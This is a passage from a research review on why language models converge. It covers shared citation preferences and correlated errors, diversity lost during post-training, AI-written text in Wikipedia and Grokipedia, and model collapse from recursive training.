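The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. A single shared ranking accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation in their preferences. The correlation between models from different companies was 0.63 to 0.70, not far below the 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company. This agreement limited the benefit of combining models. An equal mixture of all 11 left 72% of the average model's excess concentration, and the best mixture left about 55%. Using only the least concentrated model left 60%.

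This study includes a human comparison, in which eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance for those tasks. Their choices overlapped with the leading models' choices no more than expected by chance. The experts only picked papers while the models wrote text, but the models still concentrated their citations when asked only for a list. The weakness is the small panel, in which one expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks. The experts' choices could also look random because they picked carelessly, although Alemohammad and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the expert who completed most of the tasks.

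The models might have memorised each paper's citation count. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had models reword every title and abstract, then gave the new versions to GPT-5 mini. Its preferences hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 for the four rewrites that best preserved the meaning). When they moved abstracts to different records, the preference followed the abstract. GPT-5 mini was therefore not relying on the exact wording, but it could still have recognised a paper from its content.

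The favoured papers tended to propose core methods or theory, while the neglected ones tended to apply existing methods to a particular problem. The models may have learned the research community's consensus about which papers matter, or they may have learned similar patterns in how citable papers sound. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. If it is the first, survey articles may have contributed, since they summarise a field much as an encyclopedia does, but the experiments didn't test this.

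### Shared mistakes

Good models should agree on correct answers, so several researchers have looked at whether models agree on wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models both got a question wrong and had picked at random, they would have chosen the same option a third of the time. They actually did so substantially more often, especially if they came from the same company or had a similar design. One pair agreed 97% of the time, but one of those models was built from a close relative of the other. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

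Asking several models protects against error less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, which is lower than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

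Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a pair of models might accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the two models' errors are independent, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% with independent errors, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36.

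Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, training simple classifiers to read from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate model can therefore help more than choosing one from a different company. They also cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

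Some of this agreement comes from the tests. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so students who miss a question also tend to choose the same wrong option, and a chance rate of one third is too low a baseline. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, which could partly explain why better models seem to share more errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for a related pattern, groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern after overall skill was accounted for was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. These results weaken the claim that models share false beliefs, but a letter preference could not explain why models choose the same papers from shuffled lists.

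### Where could the similarity come from?

The prompt clearly explains part of the similarity between models' answers. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between the texts that different models wrote about proverbs, and changing the language of the prompt made little difference. But the models were all explaining the same proverbs, so without a comparison like the one Schaeffer and colleagues made, nobody can tell how much of that similarity is agreement. The prompt can't explain all of it, though, because the experts in the citation study saw the same lists as the models and did not converge on the same papers.

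Shared training text is the explanation most relevant to encyclopedias. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this explanation on three base models, which have had no post-training. They gave each model the start of a metaphor, preceded by a cheerful phrase typical of an assistant, and collected 100 completions on each subject. The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often it came up.

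| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

The three models shared a favourite image for doubt and another for language, and their favourites for hope were related. Similar post-training can't have caused this. The models come from different developers, but all learned from a great deal of English web text, where bridges and shadows are stock images. Ceron and colleagues found that the political balance of several English corpora was also almost identical, so two developers can end up with similar data without using the same files.

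In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which outputs models converge on. There is also some evidence that models can become alike without being trained on the same documents. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that different groups had trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, and found that their internal representations of equivalent sentences were related. The languages describe the same world, which may be enough to produce a similar internal organisation. The finding is about representations, and two models could represent a question similarly but still give different answers to it.

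Training on other models' outputs is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, OpenAI's and Qwen's models tended to be unusually similar even to models from other families. Other developers may have trained on these models' answers, or these models may write in the most typical style. The base models in the table may also have learned from chatbots, because the web contained a lot of AI-written text by the time their developers collected the data. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have included more assistant-style text. Repeating the metaphor test on base models trained only on text from before chatbots became popular would help to separate the effect of AI-written text from that of ordinary web text. Pythia would be a candidate, because its training corpus,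 The Pile, dates from around 2020.

Post-training makes many models more repetitive, but by very different amounts. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions. A post-trained Qwen3 model gave ten answers with the same meaning on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. Qwen3's base version also did so on 1.0%. The comparison is uneven because the test didn't include base versions of the Llama and Mistral models, but it suggests that developers' methods differ enough to affect how repetitive their models become.

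Different models can become either more or less alike when each one repeats itself more. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in 60% of their answers and to a thief in 40%. One answer from each will match 52% of the time. If post-training raises the river's share to 90% in both models, the answers will match 82% of the time. But if the second model started with the opposite preference and post-training raised the thief's share to 90% instead, matches would fall from 48% to 18%.

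For time, two of the three base models in the table answered "thief" most often. Yet in the original study, "thief" appeared in only 4.5% of the answers from 43 models, and "river" in 90.2%. That study used a different prompt and mostly different models, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that post-training may sometimes move models towards the same answer. Fortier and colleagues found that Llama's most common comparison sometimes changed after post-training.

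Reference works are only one part of the training text that models share, and none of these studies varied how much reference text the models were trained on. Researchers could use mistakes to trace its influence. If an error stood in an English Wikipedia article for years and appeared elsewhere only in copies, models from several companies that repeated it would almost certainly have got it from Wikipedia, directly or indirectly. Researchers could collect a few hundred such errors and compare how often models repeat them with how often they repeat similar errors from single newspaper articles. They would need to turn off web search so that the models couldn't look up the mistakes.

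## At which stage of training is diversity lost?

A model learns most of what it gets from encyclopedias during pretraining, before its developers turn it into an assistant. If the output of the base model still covers many views and the output of the assistant made from it covers few, encyclopedias are not the main reason the assistant's range is narrow. Researchers can check this when a developer releases both versions.

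### Olmo 3 from base model to assistant

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built on the same base model. The developers had continued training that model along three lines. Models in the reasoning line write out their reasoning before they answer, and models in the instruction line answer directly. Both of these lines went through three stages. The model first imitated example answers (supervised training), then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better (preference training), and finally wrote its own answers and was rewarded for good ones (reinforcement learning). In the third line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

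The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from school mathematics to story writing. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. One task used PRISM, a set of questions from people in 75 countries, many of them about contested values. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

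| Line and task | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement only, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Reasoning, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruction, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Reinforcement only, PRISM | – | – | −5 | 95% |

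Both finished assistants lost 78% of the base model's diversity on contested values, mostly during supervised training. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss of diversity in the reasoning line to its example answers, which came from only two other models. The instruction line's examples came from more sources. Its supervised training started from the reasoning model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the new examples restored some of it. Either the model had retained some of the base model's diversity in a recoverable form, or the new examples added diversity.

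Switching off the written reasoning made little difference on PRISM, where the average distance between answers rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights and not in the format of its answers. Their figures for summaries of Reddit posts fit this conclusion less well, because switching off the reasoning there doubled the distance, to nearly the base model's level, although the summaries got worse.

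The 93% for reinforcement learning alone is less reassuring than it looks, since these models may have kept their diversity because the training barely changed how they answered questions like PRISM's. The training mostly rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code. An AI judge preferred the finished assistants' PRISM answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-only models' answers only 52% to 63% of the time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the diversity of answers even on problems the model had not solved.

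### Lost errors and lost answers

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On school mathematics problems, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished reasoning model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop about 70% as large. On one programming test, the drop among correct answers was less than 10% as large as the overall drop, so nearly all the variety lost was in wrong answers.

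The base model solved 56% of the mathematics problems on the first attempt and 95% within 16 attempts. The reasoning model solved 93% on the first attempt, but did not do much better than the base model within 16. In mathematics, post-training mostly made the model reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

PRISM has no answer key, so nobody can divide its 78% in the same way.

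### Is the base model's variety real?

Base models often go off topic, and two answers that do so in different ways are far apart in an embedding even if they don't express different views. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which gave survey questions to people and models, found that base models gave many more invalid answers than post-trained ones, and cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the spread of base models' answers. Some of the diversity lost on PRISM probably came from off-topic answers rather than different views.

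The loss of diversity looks smaller when measured by whether answers contradict each other. On a scale where 1 is neutral and higher scores mean more contradiction, the base model scored 1.09 on PRISM, the reasoning model 1.04 and the instruction model 0.95. Similar answers can also each contain several views, as they did when post-training led Llama 2 to present both sides of a question. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect a narrower spread of answers but not which perspectives were lost.

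The temperature setting is a smaller worry. The researchers used 0.6 for every model. At 1.0, the setting recommended for the base model, that model's diversity would have been about 12% higher, making the loss larger. But they studied only one model family at one size. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models in the Qwen and Llama families were more diverse than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models were less diverse, so the loss could be greater in bigger models. This may also explain why Wright and colleagues found less factual diversity in larger models, which they attributed to memorisation.

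The comparison between the two lines does not isolate the effect of the training data either. The lines differ in who wrote the examples, whether the examples included reasoning, and where they started, and any of these differences could have affected when the diversity disappeared.

### Opinions before and after post-training

Opinion surveys provide a human baseline that the Olmo 3 study lacks. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and asked how each person had answered. A model whose predictions varied as much as the real answers would score 1. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22. The score fell to 0.59 after supervised training and was 0.60 after preference training and reinforcement learning.

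The base model's answers varied too much, so some of the spread was error. But its predicted distribution of opinion was closer to the real one than any post-trained version's, which suggests that the spread was not all error. Supervised training removed half of the spread and raised the share of correct predictions by less than one percentage point. A different assistant that Llama's developer built on the same base model scored 0.71, so the size of the loss depends on how a developer does the post-training.

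Post-training can also bring different developers' models closer together. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 questions from a US election survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the centre, and Llama's was moderately to the left. Post-training moved Qwen 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, leaving all three at about −2.75. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near the centre and post-trained versions to their left.

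The base models gave an almost even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. Random answers would also produce an even mix, but the three base models gave the same answer more than 85% of the time when the order of the options was reversed, so they were not choosing at random. The researchers dropped a fourth base model because it always chose the first option. The study didn't measure whether a model gives a range of positions on a single question, only how its positions varied across 46 questions.

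Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training creates, or at least greatly strengthens, the partisan pattern. This seems to conflict with the strong correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between the Olmo 3 base model's policy stances and its training text. Both could be right if a base model leans slightly toward the views in its corpus and post-training turns that lean into a consistent position.

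The example answers appear to matter a great deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions adapted from PRISM to test models repeatedly during post-training. When they trained a small Llama model on real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same base model on a set of machine-written instructions, neutral answers rose by one point and answers supporting immigration rose by 15. Both assistants had identical pretraining, so encyclopedias in the pretraining data cannot explain the difference.

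Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets mostly express the same position, which gives the model little signal for changing its stances. When they built pairs of answers with opposing positions, preference training did shift the model's stances.

Other results are more mixed. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that post-training made neutral answers to political questions more common in all three model families tested, raising them from 3% to 22% in Gemma. A simple move to the left would not produce this. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared the stages of an earlier Olmo model and found that post-training brought its answers closer to the World Values Survey but further from two other sets of survey data. *Better Aligned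 with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and the leanings of their post-training data. The effect of post-training on opinions evidently depends on the model and the survey, but there is good evidence from several model families that it can remove much of their spread.

### How a small preference becomes a large majority

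Preference training has a mathematical tendency to concentrate answers. In the usual method, people or AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If p(y) is the new probability of an answer y, p₀(y) the old one and r(y) its reward, the training maximises

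Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives the result that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives for whole strategies:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a model gives view A in 60% of its answers and view B in 40%, the reward for A is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. A's probability relative to B's then rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the model gives A in about 92% of its answers and B in about 8%. The effective number of views falls from 1.96 to 1.33.

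In the standard reward model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer A in only 55% of comparisons, yet the trained model almost always takes one side. A stronger penalty makes the effect mild, and at β = 1 the split would be only 65–35. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority view disappears. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it.

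The formula describes the result of training to completion, but real training stops earlier. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no penalty, so in theory it should have put all the probability on the best-rewarded answers. On average, though, it changed diversity by no more than seven points in any of the three lines.

Supervised training instead pushes the model towards the proportions of views in the example answers. If every example takes view A, the model will eventually take view A too, however it divided its answers before. This is a simpler explanation for the largest losses of diversity in Olmo 3 than anything in the reward formula.

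In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to always take the same side in everyday decisions between two reasonable options, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. With supervised training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and the shift appeared even when the original model had leaned the other way. They also got worse at answering from the opposite perspective when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which option matched it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability, so the other perspective had not been erased. Commercial post-training is rarely this one-sided, but the experiment shows that post-training can narrow a model's views without any change to its pretraining.

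### What becomes of a lead from pretraining

The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so a view's share before post-training still affects its share afterward. The next table shows the results for three starting shares with the same reward gap and β.

| A–B split in the base model | Reward favours A | Rewards equal | Reward favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 88–12 | 50–50 | 12–88 |
| 60–40 | 92–8 | 60–40 | 17–83 |
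| 90–10 | 99–1 | 90–10 | 55–45 |

If the raters prefer B, their preference easily reverses a 60–40 lead for A, but A keeps a 90–10 lead. A view that starts with zero probability would stay at zero in every column.

Suppose a heavily repeated encyclopedia article moves the base model's split from 50–50 to 60–40. If the reward favours A, the assistant's split is 92–8 with the article and 88–12 without it. The article shifts the split by ten percentage points in the base model but only about four in the assistant. On these assumptions, preference training adds a much larger effect of its own without amplifying the article's, and someone who examined only the assistant could wrongly attribute the whole imbalance to the encyclopedia.

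Amplification needs a reward that depends on how common an answer is. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards do depend on this, because raters systematically favour familiar text. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.2 × ln p₀(y) and the two views are otherwise equally good. With β at 0.1, the formula cubes each old probability, just as lowering the temperature to a third would. A 50–50 split stays even, but 60–40 becomes 77–23, so the article's effect grows from 10 points above an even split to 27. Whether this happens with views is uncertain, since raters could prefer familiar wording without preferring familiar positions.

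Rare answers are also harder to learn in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small agents learned a new behaviour only if enough of their groups of attempts were likely to include a success. In the example of the abandoned city, revolt made up 5% of the explanations without the encyclopedia summary and 3.3% with fifty copies of it. A batch of 16 answers would have a 56% chance of mentioning revolt at least once without the summary, and a 42% chance with the fifty copies. The copies would therefore make that explanation less likely to be rewarded, even if raters liked it.

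Post-training can do more than choose among finished answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could combine simple steps from pretraining into strategies the base model did not have. Supervised examples can also introduce a view directly. But if neither the examples nor the rewards cover a subject, the model's answers about it depend on pretraining alone.

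*Echo Chamber* (2025), the closest experiment on how pretraining and post-training interact, used mathematics. Researchers pretrained models with 150 million parameters on a mixture that included two sets of worked solutions in different styles, then applied reinforcement learning. One base model used the first style in 62% of its answers and the second in 28%, yet the second soon took over during reinforcement learning. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first set in pretraining, the first style took over instead, although the base model's starting mix was much the same. In most runs, the style that took over was the one in which the model was most accurate. Adding more of one style to the pretraining data can therefore decide which style survives post-training, but the base model's most common style is a poor predictor of the result.

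Differences created in pretraining can also last through a full round of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining text discussed AI systems, then gave every model the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Models trained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline.

A reference source's influence on a finished assistant probably varies by subject. Raters and the writers of example answers have opinions about immigration and gun control, so post-training is likely to outweigh an encyclopedia's influence on those subjects. Few of them have a preferred explanation for why an ancient city was abandoned. If drought and invasion earn equal rewards as explanations, preference training doesn't change the base model's split between them, and the encyclopedia's effect on that split remains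 in the finished assistant.

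## Does AI-written text narrow the reference sources in turn?

People can use a model trained on an encyclopedia to write the encyclopedia's next version. If the model leaves out things that human editors would have included, later models will train on a narrower source and may leave out still more. This loop does harm only if AI text makes up a lot of the reference work, covers less than the text it replaces, and ends up in the training data of new models. Researchers have measured the amount of AI text much better than what it leaves out.

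### AI text in Wikipedia

For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on recently created articles in 2024. They set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, when almost nobody wrote with AI. The Living Library, a research digest, reports that the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. It also reports that the flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and that many were self-promotional or took one side on a controversial topic.

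Wiki Education, a charity that helps students and others write Wikipedia articles, found a similar rate. Its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that a detector flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 articles the charity's participants had created since 2022. A later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the flagged share has fallen each term since staff began intervening in mid-2025.

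These are shares of new articles, and most of Wikipedia's articles are old. If English Wikipedia adds 500 articles a day and AI writes 5% of them, the site gains about 9,000 AI-written articles a year, or 0.13% of its total. This estimate leaves out AI text that people add to existing articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the overall effect of language models on articles at about 1% in certain categories.

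Citations can make AI text look more reliable than it is. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group founded in 2023, often find articles that cite a real source but misdescribe it. An AI-written passage in an article on a beetle species cited real German and French publications that were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Wikipedia's due-weight rule depends on editors knowing what the sources contain, so errors like these could distort the balance of an article that appears to follow the rule.

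In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May that allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully (InternetUA, *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ*, 2026).

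Enforcing the ban takes a lot of work. 林 explains that even a very high detector score does not justify speedy deletion, because people sometimes write in the same style as AI and detectors make mistakes. Volunteers therefore have to check the citations and the editing history themselves.

AI text can also influence Wikipedia without anyone pasting it into an article. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references point to 2,187 of them. A human editor who summarises one of these sites obeys the ban but still passes on a model's account of events.

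Editors will probably encounter more AI-written sources. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that growth was accelerating. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found AI's share of new English articles levelled off at about half in early 2025. Both findings can be true, because AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new articles stays the same.

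### Translation into small editions

Software has been writing articles for longer in small Wikipedia editions than in the English one. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and a single user generated over a million articles in Egyptian Arabic. Many of these programs fill in a template from a database, such as a census, so they add facts but hardly any views.

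404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a group called OKA, which pays contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles between Wikipedia's language editions. OKA told them to paste the text into popular chatbots, and Wikipedia's editors investigated after finding errors.

Even an accurate translation can reduce the range of views across editions if it replaces a locally written article. For example, 13 of the 14 citations that supported the Hungarian account of the Battle of Posada were in the Hungarian article. If a translation of the English article replaced it, only one of those citations would remain. In an edition with no article on the battle, the same translation would add information that its readers lacked.

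### Fewer readers

Chatbots also answer questions that people would otherwise have looked up on Wikipedia. In The Signpost, Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote in January 2026 that page views had fallen 9% since 2016 while the internet had grown 83%. InternetUA reports that in June Jimmy Wales called an 8% drop in human traffic significant but not catastrophic. Meanwhile, traffic from AI companies' bots had increased, which raises server costs.

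Wikipedia gets its editors and donations from its readers. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, notes that AI systems draw heavily on the encyclopedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't see Wikipedia's "edit" button. But an 8% fall in traffic does not necessarily mean 8% fewer editors, since the readers who leave may mostly be people who wanted a quick fact and would never have edited.

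In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) found that, among newly created, popular articles, views and edits fell more for those that resembled ChatGPT's answers than for those that did not. This doesn't establish that Wikipedia's coverage has become narrower. Losing editors would still matter more than losing readers, because editors write about neglected subjects, argue over balance and remove bad AI text.

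### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia by one model

Grokipedia is the clearest case of a model replacing an encyclopedia's editors. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025, billing it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and its model Grok writes the articles. Readers can only suggest changes. By February 2026, Grok was proposing most of the changes as well as approving them, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

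Much of Grokipedia's first version came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* found that 56% of articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. For example, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station shares the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996" with Wikipedia's. At launch, Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but their subjects attracted 69% of Wikipedia's page views. Grokipedia therefore started with subjects that Wikipedia's readers already read about rather than filling gaps in Wikipedia's coverage.

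Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on subjects from Wikipedia's 20,000 most edited articles. The pairs fell into two groups, those that matched closely and those that differed sharply. In the closely matched pairs, the political leaning of the news outlets cited was nearly the same in both encyclopedias. In the other group, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's, though still left-leaning overall. Grokipedia also had fewer references, with 21 per thousand words compared with Wikipedia's 35.

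Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models, including Grok, to rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia those from socially liberal ones. Grok also rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

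The ratings depend heavily on which model is judging. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. The instructions also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which could have favored Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

For US politicians, the difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia varies with the politician's ideology and is not simply a move to the right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* scored how conservative the writer of each biography seemed, then compared the scores with the politicians' voting records in Congress. The writer seemed more conservative in biographies of more conservative politicians, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The study suggests that the model may write about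 each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. However, its classifier could not distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so some of the steeper slope could come from fuller descriptions. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money showed no significant extra shift.

### A copy or a second opinion?

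A second encyclopedia adds a viewpoint only where it differs from the first. In the earlier example, Wikipedia's article on the abandoned city contained 2.4 effective views and left out the revolt theory. If Grokipedia copies the article, the two together still contain 2.4, and a model trained on both trains on the same account twice. If Grokipedia instead gives 20% of its space to the revolt theory and divides the rest as Wikipedia does, the two together contain 3.0 effective views.

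Supporters of Grokipedia can point out that its rewritten articles rely on partly different evidence from Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources, compared with two for Wikipedia. If the two encyclopedias favour different kinds of politician, someone who reads both may also get a wider range of views than someone who reads only one.

But a different text doesn't always contain a different view. Grokipedia calls Ohio's governor "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which changes the tone but adds no argument about abortion. Some of the extra variety also comes from poor sources, since 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Counting the distinct positions in matched articles from the two encyclopedias would settle the question, but no study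 has done this.

Errors are also harder to notice when one model writes every article. Grok can repeat the same mistake across millions of articles, while Wikipedia's editors differ and argue in public. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the encyclopedia had apparently gone unchanged for more than three months. None of about 480 archived pages had changed since 24 April, and 13,002 suggested edits were awaiting review, including one noting that Musk's company SpaceX had gone public in June.

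AI assistants nevertheless pass on what Grokipedia contains. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by the marketing firm Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. These citations show that assistants fetched Grokipedia's pages to answer questions, but not whether developers have trained models on the encyclopedia, which would complete the loop.

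### How rare cases disappear

The theory of what happens next comes mostly from research on model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare cases disappeared first. Later models' output bore little resemblance to the original text, and a prompt about medieval church towers eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

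Chance alone can remove a rare view. Suppose each new model trains on 50 documents written by the previous model and reproduces their proportions exactly. An explanation with a 5% share, such as the revolt theory, has an 8% chance of being absent from the first 50 documents and a chance of over 60% of having vanished by the tenth round. Once it is gone, no later model can recover it. Most runs lose the explanation, but it tends to become more common in the runs that keep it, so its average share over many runs stays at 5%.

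Models that favour likely answers lose rare views more predictably. Suppose AI text gives the revolt theory half the space it had in the previous edition of an encyclopedia, and a model rewrites a random portion of each new edition while human text fills the rest unchanged. If the theory starts at 5%, its share changes as follows:

| Portion the model rewrites each round | Share after 1 round | Share after 10 rounds |
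|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.005% |

If AI-written articles add 0.13% to Wikipedia each year, ten annual rounds would reduce the theory's share only to 4.97%. The last row shows an encyclopedia that a model completely rewrites. It exaggerates the danger because real models also learn from other text, where the theory still appears.

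Keeping the human text changes the outcome. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the earlier experiments mostly discarded the old data in each round, whereas real developers add new text to what they already have. They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which E is the error after training on the original data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the error after n rounds is n × E. If the output accumulates alongside the old data, the error is at most

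E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

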